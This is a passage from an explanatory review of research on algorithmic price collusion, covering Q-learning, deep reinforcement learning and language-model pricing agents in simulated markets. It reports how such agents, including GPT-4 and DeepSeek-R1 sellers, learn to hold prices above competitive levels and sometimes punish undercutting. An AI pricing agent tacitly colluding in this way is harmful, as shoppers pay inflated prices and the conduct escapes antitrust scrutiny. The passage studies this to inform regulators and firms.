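Calvano and colleagues suggested that firms could train a program offline in a simulated market and launch it once it had finished learning. Researchers already do this in their experiments. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gave every participant in its experiment the same fully trained Q-learning strategy, because learning during live trading would have been impractically slow. A firm could also program the same kind of rule directly, according to the study.

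If a firm writes the rule by hand, learning speed no longer matters. But then the software did not discover collusion by itself, and the case falls under den Boer and colleagues' exception for programs coded to collude.

They reply to the suggestion of offline training that pricing differs from board games. A program can master Go by playing against itself because it knows the rules, but a shop doesn't know how customers will respond to a price until it tries it. This argument seems too strong for an established shop, which could estimate demand from years of sales records, but it is persuasive for a new product.

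The shop would also need a simulated rival to train against, and the real rival may behave differently. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that collusion consistently broke down outside the training environment unless they restricted the programs' strategies. Offline training removes the wait only if what the program learned still works after launch.

### Learners that generalise

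The slowness of Q-learning tables may be a poor guide to real pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in pricing, and vendors have good reason to prefer methods that learn more from each sale.

One way to do so is function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula. The formula contains adjustable numbers, called weights, and gives an estimate for any combination of prices. Suppose a program learns that cutting its price from 1.78 to 1.62 worked out badly. Adjusting the weights to reflect this will usually also lower its estimate for a cut from 1.82 to 1.66. With a table, the program would have to learn about each cut separately.

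Hettich's deep Q-learning programs used a neural network as the formula. In the standard duopoly, the network's 1,647 weights replaced a table of 3,375 cells. With three firms, the table would grow to 50,625 cells, but the network needed only 32 more weights. Each program kept its last 5,000 observations. In every period, it trained on 32 of them picked at random, so it used each one about 32 times on average before discarding it.

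Prices in Hettich's duopoly began to rise after about 20,000 periods, and Δ averaged 0.63 at the end of 100,000-period runs. Hettich's own Q-learning runs reached 0.67 after a million periods. When one firm was forced to cut its price, its rival also cut its price, and both firms were back near their old prices within about five periods.

Programs that use simpler formulas can also keep prices high. Jeschonneck's *Collusion among autonomous pricing algorithms utilizing function approximation methods* tested programs that used linear function approximation, where each estimate is a weighted sum of features of the situation, and eligibility traces, which spread the credit for a profit over several recent choices. Prices stayed above the competitive level, but a firm that deviated could often exploit its rival in the short term. More memory may also help a network. In *Beyond Human Intervention*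 (2025), deep Q-learning programs that took the last ten states into account settled faster than programs that used a table, though they still needed many iterations.

A program can also save time by experimenting more selectively. A standard Q-learner's random experiments include prices that have already failed hundreds of times. Frick used soft actor-critic programs, which have two kinds of neural network. The critic estimates the value of each price in each situation, and the actor draws a price from a bell curve centred on its current best estimate. Training keeps average randomness near a target, but the width of the curve can vary between situations, so the program can experiment less where the best price is clear and more where it isn't.

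Frick ran 100 duopolies in the standard market for 50,000 periods, about six years at one price an hour. Frick then froze the programs and tested them with a forced price cut like that of Calvano and colleagues. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). In those cases the rival punished the cut for one period, and both firms then gradually raised their prices again. Most of the profitable cuts gained very little, typically hundredths of a percent.

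| Learning run | Periods | At one price an hour | At 30 prices an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, round figure | 1,000,000 | 114 years | 3.8 years |
| Q-learning, midpoint of the original settings | 850,000 | 97 years | 3.2 years |
| Deep Q-learning, full run (Hettich) | 100,000 | 11 years | 139 days |
| Soft actor-critic, full run (Frick) | 50,000 | 5.7 years | 69 days |
| Deep Q-learning, prices start to rise (Hettich) | 20,000 | 2.3 years | 28 days |

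Frick greatly improves learning speed, but the collusion is weaker than the headline suggests. Δ averaged only about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. Frick gives 0.40 as the benchmark for firms that price at random, so most of these programs earned no more than such firms would.

An unprofitable price cut is evidence of collusion only if prices are high, because undercutting is also unattractive when prices are already low. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of cuts were unprofitable. The share fell to 29% at 30,000 periods before rising to 36%. Frick found that unprofitable cuts and high prices tend to occur together, but the correlation was only 0.20.

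Frick also repeated the unprofitable cuts for five periods in a row, and 83% of them remained unprofitable. This test is stricter than a single cut but less strict than the best-possible-plan test by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

Frick's programs also avoid the discounting problem by maximising average profit per period over an unlimited future. A learning phase of any finite length has no effect on that average, so six years of poor profits do not count against a program, although they would matter to the firm's owner.

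In one of Frick's side experiments, the programs learned much faster. Using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another deep-learning method, they pushed Δ above 0.80 within about 5,000 periods, or seven months at hourly pricing. They charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a rival could have undercut them without being punished. Until a rival did so, shoppers would still have paid nearly monopoly prices.

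### Richer markets

Faster learners also let researchers study markets too large for a Q-learning table, where the results conflict. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared Q-learning tables with deep Q-learning and PPO in three kinds of duopoly. One was the standard market. In the other two, shoppers always bought from the cheaper firm, with each firm's capacity unlimited in one and capped in the other. The table shows the approximate average Δ for pairs of identical programs.

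| Market | Q-learning table | Deep Q-learning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard duopoly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cheapest firm takes all | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cheapest firm takes all, capacity limits | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that deep learning makes collusion less likely. They argue that tabular Q-learning can lock on to a run of high profits because it updates immediately after each experience, while deep Q-learning shuffles old experiences, which breaks up such runs.

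But Hettich used deep Q-learning in the same standard market and got a Δ of 0.63, not 0.1. Hettich searched for a suitable learning rate and memory size, and found that programs with small memories priced almost competitively. Deng and colleagues deliberately kept their network designs uniform instead of tuning them for each method. Hettich's programs also maximised average profit, while Deng and colleagues' maximised discounted profit. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Frick's PPO programs also priced far higher than Deng and colleagues' did. Knowing that a firm uses deep reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to predict its prices, even roughly.

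Pricing programs can learn to collude even when stock is limited. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) models sellers who, like airlines, have a fixed number of units to sell by a deadline. Deep Q-learning and PPO programs learned to collude in this market, although in theory the deadline should rule collusion out. Nobody can punish a price cut made in the last period, so both firms will cut then. That leaves them nothing to lose by cutting in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The programs colluded because they learn imperfectly and the selling season was long enough. They stopped colluding when the researchers deliberately made the learning targets unstable.

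However, the evidence for punishment in that market is thin. In *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) examined an earlier version of the work and found that the reactions to forced price cuts were mild and had almost no effect on profit. They similarly criticize Hettich for not directly testing whether cutting the price was unprofitable. In their view, high prices among deep-learning programs usually come from unstable or incomplete learning. Frick's paper, which appeared ten months later, does test profitability, so the critique's verdict is now somewhat too broad.

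Longer price histories seem to weaken collusion. When Deng and colleagues gave Q-learning programs a memory of two or three periods of both firms' prices instead of one, prices fell, though they stayed above the competitive level. But with 15 possible prices, a program with a three-period memory has a table of about 171 million cells. Each run lasted a million periods, so a program could have updated at most 0.6% of its table. The lower prices may therefore reflect too little training time, and may be weak evidence of how programs would price once they had fully learned to use a long memory.

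Adding competitors reduces collusion more consistently. In Hettich's simulations, Δ fell from 0.63 with two firms to 0.30 with three and to zero with seven. Giving the programs more time or a bigger network made no significant difference, but showing each one only the average, lowest and highest of last period's prices raised Δ to 0.57 with three firms and 0.36 with four. In Frick's simulations, Δ fell only from about 0.30 to 0.25 with a third firm, but with four firms the programs needed about 100,000 periods before punishments made a sizeable share of price cuts unprofitable.

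Hettich also added a third seller that simply matched the lowest price from the previous period, a common strategy on Amazon. The two learning programs still reached a Δ of 0.73. They don't have to keep adapting to a fixed rule, so counting sellers may overstate how hard it is to collude in a market where only two of them run learning software.

### Where the objection holds

Slow learning is a decisive objection to Q-learning tables that start untrained in a live market. They would need to price at random for decades, which no shop will allow, and learning takes even longer in larger markets. A forecast should give almost no weight to this route to collusion, except perhaps in markets with so many transactions that a few seconds of sales are informative.

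The objection about learning speed is much weaker against learning algorithms in general. In the same artificial duopoly, the time needed to learn has dropped from about a century to about six years, and Frick notes that margins at German petrol stations took a couple of years to rise after pricing software spread. Better methods may close the remaining gap. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about business, and the four in Lee's market played for only 200 periods.

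Den Boer and colleagues asked for more than speed. They set out five conditions for a convincing demonstration: demand should be random, firms should not know the demand function, researchers should measure profit over the firm's actual planning horizon, the programs should not need to start at the same time, and they should also do well against reasonable competitive rivals. Frick's study is the best evidence so far on speed, but its demand has no random shocks and it measures profit at the end of training. It also sets the range of permitted prices using the competitive and monopoly prices, which a firm would not know. Both firms run the same algorithm and start at the same time.

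To forecast collusion in a particular market, it helps to know how many informative price changes the software will go through before costs, products or competitors change. A seller whose product lasts 30 days and who reprices every half hour gets 1,440. None of the programs above, starting from scratch, learned to punish price cuts within that many changes, so a forecast of collusion there would have to rest on knowledge built into the software before launch.

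## Tests with new rivals and other learning rules

Pricing software trained before launch has to work against rivals that were not in its training. Eschenbaum and colleagues used a transfer test to check whether it does, training agents in one setting and running them in another.

### Swapping partners

They trained pairs of Q-learning programs in the standard duopoly, with 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels. The programs had a one-period memory, as in the original experiment, but chose from 20 possible prices. Average Δ after training ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, and a forced price cut led to punishment and then recovery, much as Calvano and colleagues had found.

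The researchers then paired each program with a new rival from a different training run. Costs, demand and learning settings stayed the same. The two runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines which random prices a program tries and when. The researchers also froze both programs' tables, so each program kept using the strategy it had learned.

Collusion disappeared. Profits over the first 1,000 periods averaged about what competition would produce, and they did not recover when the programs played for longer. In further tests, the new rival also had different costs from the old one, and Δ was 72% lower on average than in training. It fell most when the two firms' costs were close. When some of the extra profit remained, most of it went to the firm with lower costs.

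If both programs kept updating their tables after the swap, Δ eventually rose back to a fairly high level, even without random experiments. But this again took so many periods that Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt any firm could wait for it. Training this kind of program before launch therefore only delays the long learning period.

### Why the strategies do not transfer

The programs had overfitted, meaning they had learned the quirks of one partner instead of a pattern that holds for others. Each program's table contains a reply to all 400 possible pairs of prices, but two programs that have settled visit only a few of these. Many different sets of replies can support the same high price. Eschenbaum and colleagues show two pairs of programs that settled on identical prices but reacted to the same forced price cut with quite different sequences of moves.

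Suppose that two programs trained together both return to the high price after both charge 1.50, while in another pair the same prices lead to a further round of cuts. If a program from the first pair is matched with one from the second and both charge 1.50, the first will raise its price while the second is still cutting. The resulting combination of prices may not have occurred in either program's training since the early stages, when its rival was pricing mostly at random.

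The researchers also mapped where each of the 400 pairs of starting prices leads. With one trained pair of programs, some starting prices led to the collusive price and others to different resting points. With another, all of them led to the collusive price. When the researchers combined one program from each pair, there were several resting points, none of them the collusive price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a single resting point for most of their pairs of programs, which can make collusion look robust, but the resting point depends on both programs' tables.

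To make collusion persist with new partners, Eschenbaum and colleagues restricted each program's input to its own last price, which cut its table from 400 rows to 20. Δ was high in training at only some of the cost levels, mainly the higher ones, but where it was high, it stayed almost the same with a new partner.

The design partly guarantees this result, because a frozen program that can't see its rival's price will go through the same sequence of prices whoever the rival is. It also can't punish a price cut, so these high prices don't count as collusion as Calvano and colleagues define it. The prices were also less stable than this result suggests, since profits fell when the programs kept learning after the swap.

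Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should look at whether rivals coordinate on the design of their pricing software. Rivals that train their software separately are unlikely to collude by accident, but they might collude if they first agreed on how to build it, including what it observes and which prices it can choose. They could coordinate without a secret meeting, because pricing specialists may know how their counterparts at other firms work, or an industry may come to share a view of the best design. A common supplier would have a similar effect.

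The Δ measured in training applies to forecasts about firms whose programs have long trained against each other. The Δ measured after the swap is a better guide to firms whose programs trained separately, and for standard Q-learning it is close to zero. However, the experiments did not include programs trained against a wide variety of partners. A careful vendor might train a program this way, which would discourage it from relying on one partner's habits. The swap can be done with any kind of agent, including a language model.

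### Two learners that cannot punish

Other researchers doubt that the high prices in training were collusion. They think the programs failed to discover that undercutting was profitable. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) report in *Learning to Charge More* that Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration, not to sophisticated algorithms. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) add in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that the programs in this line of work kept too little information to make threats, and that they priced above the competitive level only when the researchers limited their ability to explore.

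A small market from *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how this can happen. Two firms with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2. Shoppers buy 3 − p units in total, where p is the lower price, all from the cheaper firm or split equally if the prices match. If both firms charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. A firm that charges 0.5 while its rival charges 2 earns 1.25, and the rival earns nothing. In any single period, a firm therefore earns more by charging 0.5, whatever its rival does.

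Suppose each firm sets its price with a program that has no memory of past prices. The program stores only two numbers, its estimates of the profit from the low price and from the high price, and it charges whichever price has the higher estimate. After each period, it moves the estimate for the price it charged halfway towards the profit it made and leaves the other unchanged. For simplicity, it ignores future profits. Both programs start with estimates of 0.90 for the low price and 0.80 for the high one.

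| What happens | Prices (A, B) | A's estimates afterwards (low, high) | B's estimates afterwards (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the low price | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.76, 0.80 |
| Both switch to the high price | 2, 2 | 0.76, 0.90 | 0.76, 0.90 |
| Many periods later | 2, 2 | 0.76, 1.00 | 0.76, 1.00 |
| A tries the low price once, at random | 0.5, 2 | 1.01, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.50 |
| Next period | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.82, 1.00 | 0.69, 0.50 |
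| Next period | 2, 0.5 | 0.82, 0.50 | 0.97, 0.50 |
| Next period | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.72, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.50 |

Without the random experiment in the fourth row, both firms would charge 2 forever. Neither could punish the other, because neither program has any memory of past prices. Each program has tried the low price only when its rival was also charging it, so it estimates that price's value at 0.76 and never learns that undercutting would earn 1.25.

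After the experiment, both programs abandon the high price and end up charging 0.5. Their estimates for the low price drift towards 0.625, which is still above their estimates of 0.50 for the high price.

### Learning in step

In the first two rows of the table, both programs abandon the low price in the same period. Each program experiments independently, but its profit depends on both firms' choices, so the two sets of estimates tend to move together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. A spell of low prices reduces both programs' profit estimates for the low price at about the same time. Both then return to the high price, so neither records the profit it would have earned by returning alone.

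They analysed this mathematically in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each player has $2 and either keeps it or puts it in a shared pot, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and split equally. Sharing corresponds to charging the high price. At g = 1.8, each player gets $3.60 if both share and $2 if neither does, while a player who keeps the money when the other shares gets $3.80.

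With ε again standing for the probability of a random choice, Banchio and Mantegazza proved that two Q-learners can settle into a mostly cooperative state if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.8, the limit is about 0.67, so even programs that choose at random in half of all periods could sustain cooperation. Researchers typically set the rate of random choice at 0.1 or less.

The proof assumes that both programs start with identical estimates and that each update is vanishingly small. With updates of ordinary size, its predictions can fail. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated the same game and cut ε from 0.1 to 0.00001, which should have made cooperation more common, but cooperation became rarer for g up to 1.6. The coupling does occur in simulations, but the formula does not reliably predict when it will last.

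### Learning from prices not charged

The trap in the example depends on each program updating only the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared this rule with an alternative in a market where the cheaper of two firms makes every sale. Each firm had a unit cost of 2 and could choose among 100 prices from 0.01 to 10. Prices settled well above the competitive level when programs updated only the price they had charged. They were competitive when programs instead updated all 100 prices every period, using the profit each price would have earned against the rival's actual price.

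In the two-price market, the second method works at once. After the first period at 0.5, each program calculates that charging 2 would have earned nothing, so its estimate for the high price falls from 0.80 to 0.40. Its estimate for the low price stays higher from then on. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that a program that learns about all its actions at the same rate will find the best one whenever a single action is best no matter what the rival does.

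To use this method, a firm needs to know its rival's price and roughly how many shoppers it would have gained or lost at a different price. A large retailer with a demand model can estimate the second. Even partial knowledge seems to reduce collusion. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) reports that Asker and colleagues substantially reduced collusion by giving the programs minimal information and the fact that demand falls as prices rise. It's therefore risky to apply results from programs that know nothing about demand to commercial software that has this knowledge.

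This remedy doesn't always work, though. Xu and Zhao cite a study by Decarolis and colleagues of an auction with three unequal bidders, where updating every action made bidding less competitive. That auction has several equilibria, so bidders that learn to play an equilibrium may not reach a competitive one.

### How long a mistake can last

In the worked example, a single experiment was enough to end the high price, but returning to it would be harder. Once the estimates have settled at 0.625 for the low price and 0.50 for the high price, a firm that tries the high price alone earns nothing, and its estimate for that price falls further. The estimate rises to 0.75, above the low price's, only if both firms try the high price in the same period. If each firm experiments independently once in 1,000 periods, both do so together only once in a million periods.

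Xu and Zhao proved this asymmetry for two memoryless Q-learners in markets where the cheaper firm takes all the sales. Without experiments, the programs can get stuck at any price that both of them charge. With occasional experiments, a chain of single experiments can always lead from a high price down to the competitive one, but leaving the competitive state takes at least two experiments at once. As experiments become rarer, the share of time spent at the competitive price approaches 100%, which makes the competitive state the only "stochastically stable" one.

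However, the theorem doesn't cover how long this takes, and in their simulations the time rose very steeply as the weight on future profit increased. This happens because the update rule adds δ times the highest estimate. If the best price earns a profit of 1 per period and δ is 0.95, its value is 20. A price that earns nothing still gets a target of 0.95 × 20 = 19. Random experiments therefore keep making bad prices look almost as good as the best one, which undoes the progress that profitable experiments make towards competition.

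Xu and Zhao model the process as a random walk, in which each experiment moves the market one step closer to the competitive state, one step further away, or not at all. If the competitive state is 50 steps away and each experiment has a 30% chance of moving closer and a 20% chance of moving further away, getting there takes an average of 480 experiments by their formula. If the two chances are reversed, it takes about 19 billion. They estimate that when future profit matters a lot, programs that experiment at random are more likely to move the market further away than closer. Stopping just one of the two firms from trying unprofitable prices made moving closer the more likely outcome.

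Staggered adoption may have a similar effect. Xu and Zhao cite work by Lambin in which prices become competitive when one firm finishes experimenting before the other enters the market. Real firms seldom install software on the same day, but simulated rivals usually start learning at the same moment, as den Boer and colleagues complained.

The theorem does not cover programs that remember past prices, such as those of Calvano and colleagues. It also excludes programs that rarely try prices they expect to do poorly, because these programs can be as unlikely to leave a high price as to reach one.

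Firms may also stop experimenting altogether, since experiments cost money. Chica and colleagues study this case for programs with a one-period memory and give two conditions under which all firms charge a particular high price forever. First, when experiments end, each program must rank that price above all others, both after the prices just charged and after a period in which everyone charged the high price. Second, after such a period, its estimate for any other price must not exceed the value of earning the high-price profit forever. In the standard duopoly with δ = 0.95, that value at the monopoly price is 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75.

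Both conditions can hold even when undercutting would be profitable, because they depend only on the program's estimate of that profit, and nothing corrects a wrong estimate once the experiments stop. Chica and colleagues also prove that programs starting with no information can lock in the high price. They do this by calculating the chance that every firm happens to charge that price throughout the experimental phase. That chance is a lower bound on the probability of lock-in, and with two firms and 15 prices it is at most 1 in 50,625. The true probability may be far higher, because programs can reach the same state in other ways, but the proof shows only that lock-in can happen. The same argument shows that firms can lock in the competitive price.

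### High prices against a good learner

It might seem that high prices need either threats or bad learning. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that they need neither.

Their first seller uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the extra profit the seller would have made by always charging the single price that turned out to be best in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does. This kind of algorithm meets the objection of Asker and colleagues because it accounts for what other prices would have earned. The second seller enters the market later and tries to make money there.

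Suppose two sellers have zero costs, and shoppers buy one unit per period from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. Competition would push the price almost to zero. Now suppose the second seller instead picks a random price between 0 and 1 each period, regardless of its rival's price. If the first seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. If it uses a no-regret algorithm, it will therefore settle near 0.5 and earn about 0.25 per period. The second seller makes the sale when its own price is below 0.5, and earns about 0.125. Shoppers pay 0.375 on average.

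The first seller has no reason to charge less, because there is no fixed price to undercut. The second seller can do better by choosing its random prices more carefully. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated that, with up to 200 possible prices, shoppers pay around 0.7 on average under the best pattern of random prices, and both sellers earn roughly the same.

The theorem itself is more general and less precise. If the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however finely the sellers can adjust their prices. The proof guarantees only a small fraction. Neither strategy relies on threats, and if the first seller's algorithm also meets a stricter version of the no-regret condition, the two strategies form an approximate equilibrium, so neither seller could gain much by switching to any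 other algorithm.

This result depends heavily on the mix of sellers in the market. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that prices become competitive when both sellers use common types of no-regret algorithm, so a regulator who tested two copies of the first seller's software against each other would find nothing wrong. Here the high prices occur in the mixed market, although Calvano and colleagues suspected that mixed competitors would coordinate less easily.

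The assumption that no shopper leaves the market when prices rise favours high prices. The first seller also knows the probability of each price its rival might charge, which a real shop could only estimate from past prices.

### Whether an artefact matters

Shoppers pay a high price whether or not the pricing software has learned to punish price cuts. In the two-price market, they pay four times the competitive price because of something the programs have not learned. Chica and colleagues note that such a market would probably escape both the law and the tests. US law requires an agreement, which the firms do not have, and an investigator who looks for punishment after a price cut may not find any.

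The opposing argument is that firms will replace software that has learned badly. If so, the high prices will last only until the next upgrade, and simulations of crude programs will exaggerate the long-term danger.

But an upgrade that fixes the mistake may not be profitable. Suppose both firms in the two-price market are stuck at the high price of 2, and firm A installs software that also learns from the price it did not charge. The new software soon estimates that undercutting would earn 1.25 instead of 1, and switches to the low price. A earns 1.25 for one period. Firm B's estimate for the high price then drops to 0.50, so B also moves to the low price, and from then on each firm earns about 0.625. Reinstalling the old software wouldn't help A, because B no longer charges the high price.

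So one firm's upgrade is enough to end the high price in this market, but a firm that foresaw the result would not install it. Conjeaud studied a related choice, in which two firms each pick how often their memoryless Q-learning program will experiment, knowing the long-run profits that will result. In every equilibrium, both earn more than they would under competition. Each has an incentive to experiment more than is good for the pair, which weakens collusion without eliminating it. The firms can adjust only this rate, so they can't switch to a different kind of learner.

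The argument from upgrades is more convincing when better software would gain at a rival's expense and keep the gain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found such gains against Q-learning programs with frozen tables, but a rival that keeps learning could take the gain away, as B does in the example. The case for upgrading then depends largely on how firms evaluate new pricing software. In the two-price market, the upgrade would do better in a one-period trial, but the program that never discovered undercutting would do better in any longer trial.

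## Pricing experiments with language models

Language models learn a great deal from vast amounts of training text, some of it about price wars and cartels, before they set any prices, whereas Q-learning programs start with no knowledge of markets. In simulated markets, language models reach high prices after days' worth of price changes, while Q-learning programs need decades' worth. How high the prices go depends on the model, the wording of its instructions and the other sellers in the market.

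### How a language model sets a price

An experimenter can turn a language model into a pricing agent by sending it a message each period and reading a price out of the reply. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, built the design that several later studies adapt, including Lee's. Each message opens with an instruction, such as to maximise the user's long-run profit, and then gives the unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of the last 100 periods. As in Lee's market, the model's only other memory is the plans and insights it wrote down in the previous period, and it isn't given the demand formula. It also isn't told that its rival is a computer.

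Before testing competition, Fish and colleagues put each of five models alone in a market to see whether it could find the monopoly price. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 did so in all three of its runs, and after the first 100 periods it nearly always earned 99% of the available profit. In a further test, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in 12 of 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only six of 12 when the researchers erased them every period.

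At one price an hour, 100 periods take about four days, compared with almost a century for a typical Q-learning run. The objection that no firm could wait for the learning to finish therefore doesn't apply to these agents, at least in a market where sales follow the demand formula exactly. Prices stayed high when Fish and colleagues added random shocks to demand, but the shocks changed a firm's sales by only about 1% at the competitive price and 5% at the monopoly price. By comparison, a shop that had 1,000 visitors a day and repriced every hour would typically see its hourly sales vary by about 16% through chance alone.

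### How much the wording matters

In the main experiment, GPT-4 ran both firms in the standard duopoly for 300 periods. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that share most of their text, including the statement that long-run profit is the top priority. The profitability prompt also warns against actions that undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt encourages risky or aggressive experiments and states that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither prompt mentions cooperation or retaliation.

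Each prompt led to prices above the competitive level across its 21 runs. With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, and the average profit corresponded to a Δ of about 0.55. With the profitability prompt, prices were substantially higher and exceeded the monopoly price in some runs, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

The undercutting prompt states a fact about demand that the profitability prompt omits, and Asker and colleagues had shown that such a fact can change how Q-learning programs behave. But when the researchers asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, the agents answered yes in 20 of 20 trials with either prompt. The model already had the information, so the extra sentence seems to have changed what it paid attention to.

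The agents' written plans support this explanation. Agents given the undercutting prompt wrote more often about undercutting and exploring, while those given the profitability prompt wrote more often about keeping prices where they were. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set that period's price again. Over 3,024 replays, the price rose by 0.039 on average, just under a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The replays also erased the agent's insights, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

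Evidence of punishment is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimate that if a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the profitability prompt would cut its own by about 0.01 in the next period, and by about 0.02 in the long run if the rival's price stayed down. With the undercutting prompt, the long-run cut would be about 0.003. They describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments, but the reactions are smaller than in ordinary competition, where a firm that cared only about the current period would cut its price by about 0.04.

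If the agents reacted to large cuts in the same proportion, a firm that dropped from the monopoly price to 1.66 and stayed there would earn about 0.39 per period instead of 0.34. The estimates come from price movements that happened to occur during the runs, and the agents might react more harshly to a large cut. But as with some of the Q-learning programs, prices may stay high mainly because neither seller tries hard enough to undercut the other.

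Wording can also have unexpected effects. Economic theory predicts that impatient firms collude less, so Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the change, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. They speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model give it more attention.

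The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect in auctions. Two GPT-4 bidders each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction when told that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

A shopkeeper who wrote the profitability prompt would have no reason to think it anticompetitive. Asking the model wouldn't help either, since ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked whether the prompt would lead a seller into collusion. A firm that wants to know how its prompt affects prices has to test it in a market, as the CMA advises.

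### Unequal sellers and larger markets

Rival firms are unlikely to give their software identical goals and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied such differences one at a time in the same demand model. Most of their sellers ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model that a firm can run on its own machines. The prompt gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted sellers, which should care only about the current period, a discount factor of 0. They ran each market 10 times, ending each run when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

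| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 1.78 | 21% |
| Patient language model against a Q-learner with a frozen table | 1.51* | 2% |
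| Patient language model against a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58* | 8% |

\* Prices never settled, so this is the average of the lowest price in the final period.

Unequal patience roughly halved the price increase, and unequal data reduced it by about two-thirds. The seller that couldn't see its rival's prices tended to hold its own steady. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the better-informed seller first tried a higher price, got no response, and settled on a price slightly below its rival's.

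Patience made a difference here but not in the discounting test by Fish and colleagues. Their instructions expressed a preference for earlier profit, which leaves plenty of reason to care about the future, whereas the instructions here included a discount factor of 0, which leaves none.

The Q-learners in this study had first trained against each other. Keppo and colleagues attribute the failure to collude to incompatible methods, saying that a Q-learner cannot interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But Eschenbaum and colleagues found that Q-learning programs stop colluding with any unfamiliar partner, including another Q-learner, so unfamiliarity alone may explain the failure. The Q-learners also had little training. If exploration faded at the rate Keppo and colleagues give, each Q-learner would have made about 250 random price choices in total, compared with 250,000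 in the closer analysis by Calvano and colleagues.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers, and reported prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. All three percentages are measured against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so the table below recalculates each percentage using the competitive price for that number of sellers, which comes from the demand formula. It also shows how far prices had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level.

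| Patient sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for this number of sellers | Above that price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51* | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

\* Prices never settled, so this is the average of the lowest price in the final period.

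Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of their size. With five sellers, even the lowest price was about 15% above the competitive price. Adding sellers beyond three clearly weakened the effect, but the reported 3% makes five sellers look much more competitive than they were.

### Telling the model not to collude

Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the study with GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, using five runs per market. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, which is 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price of 1.93. If both firms charged 2.31, Δ would be only about 0.14. Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one lowered the average price to 2.00, and giving the sellers unequal data lowered it to 2.09. Either change would help shoppers, but they would still pay more than a cartel would charge. If both firms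 charged 2.00, Δ would be about 0.96, so the patient and short-sighted pair came closer to a successful cartel's profit than the two patient sellers did.

The researchers then told the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The average price for two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the unit cost of 1. At that price each firm would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit, and an owner who noticed would presumably reword or delete the instruction. GPT-5-mini also priced at about 1.05 when both sellers were short-sighted and had not been told to avoid collusion, although a seller that maximised its immediate profit would charge far more. The model seems to have overreacted to its instructions in both directions.

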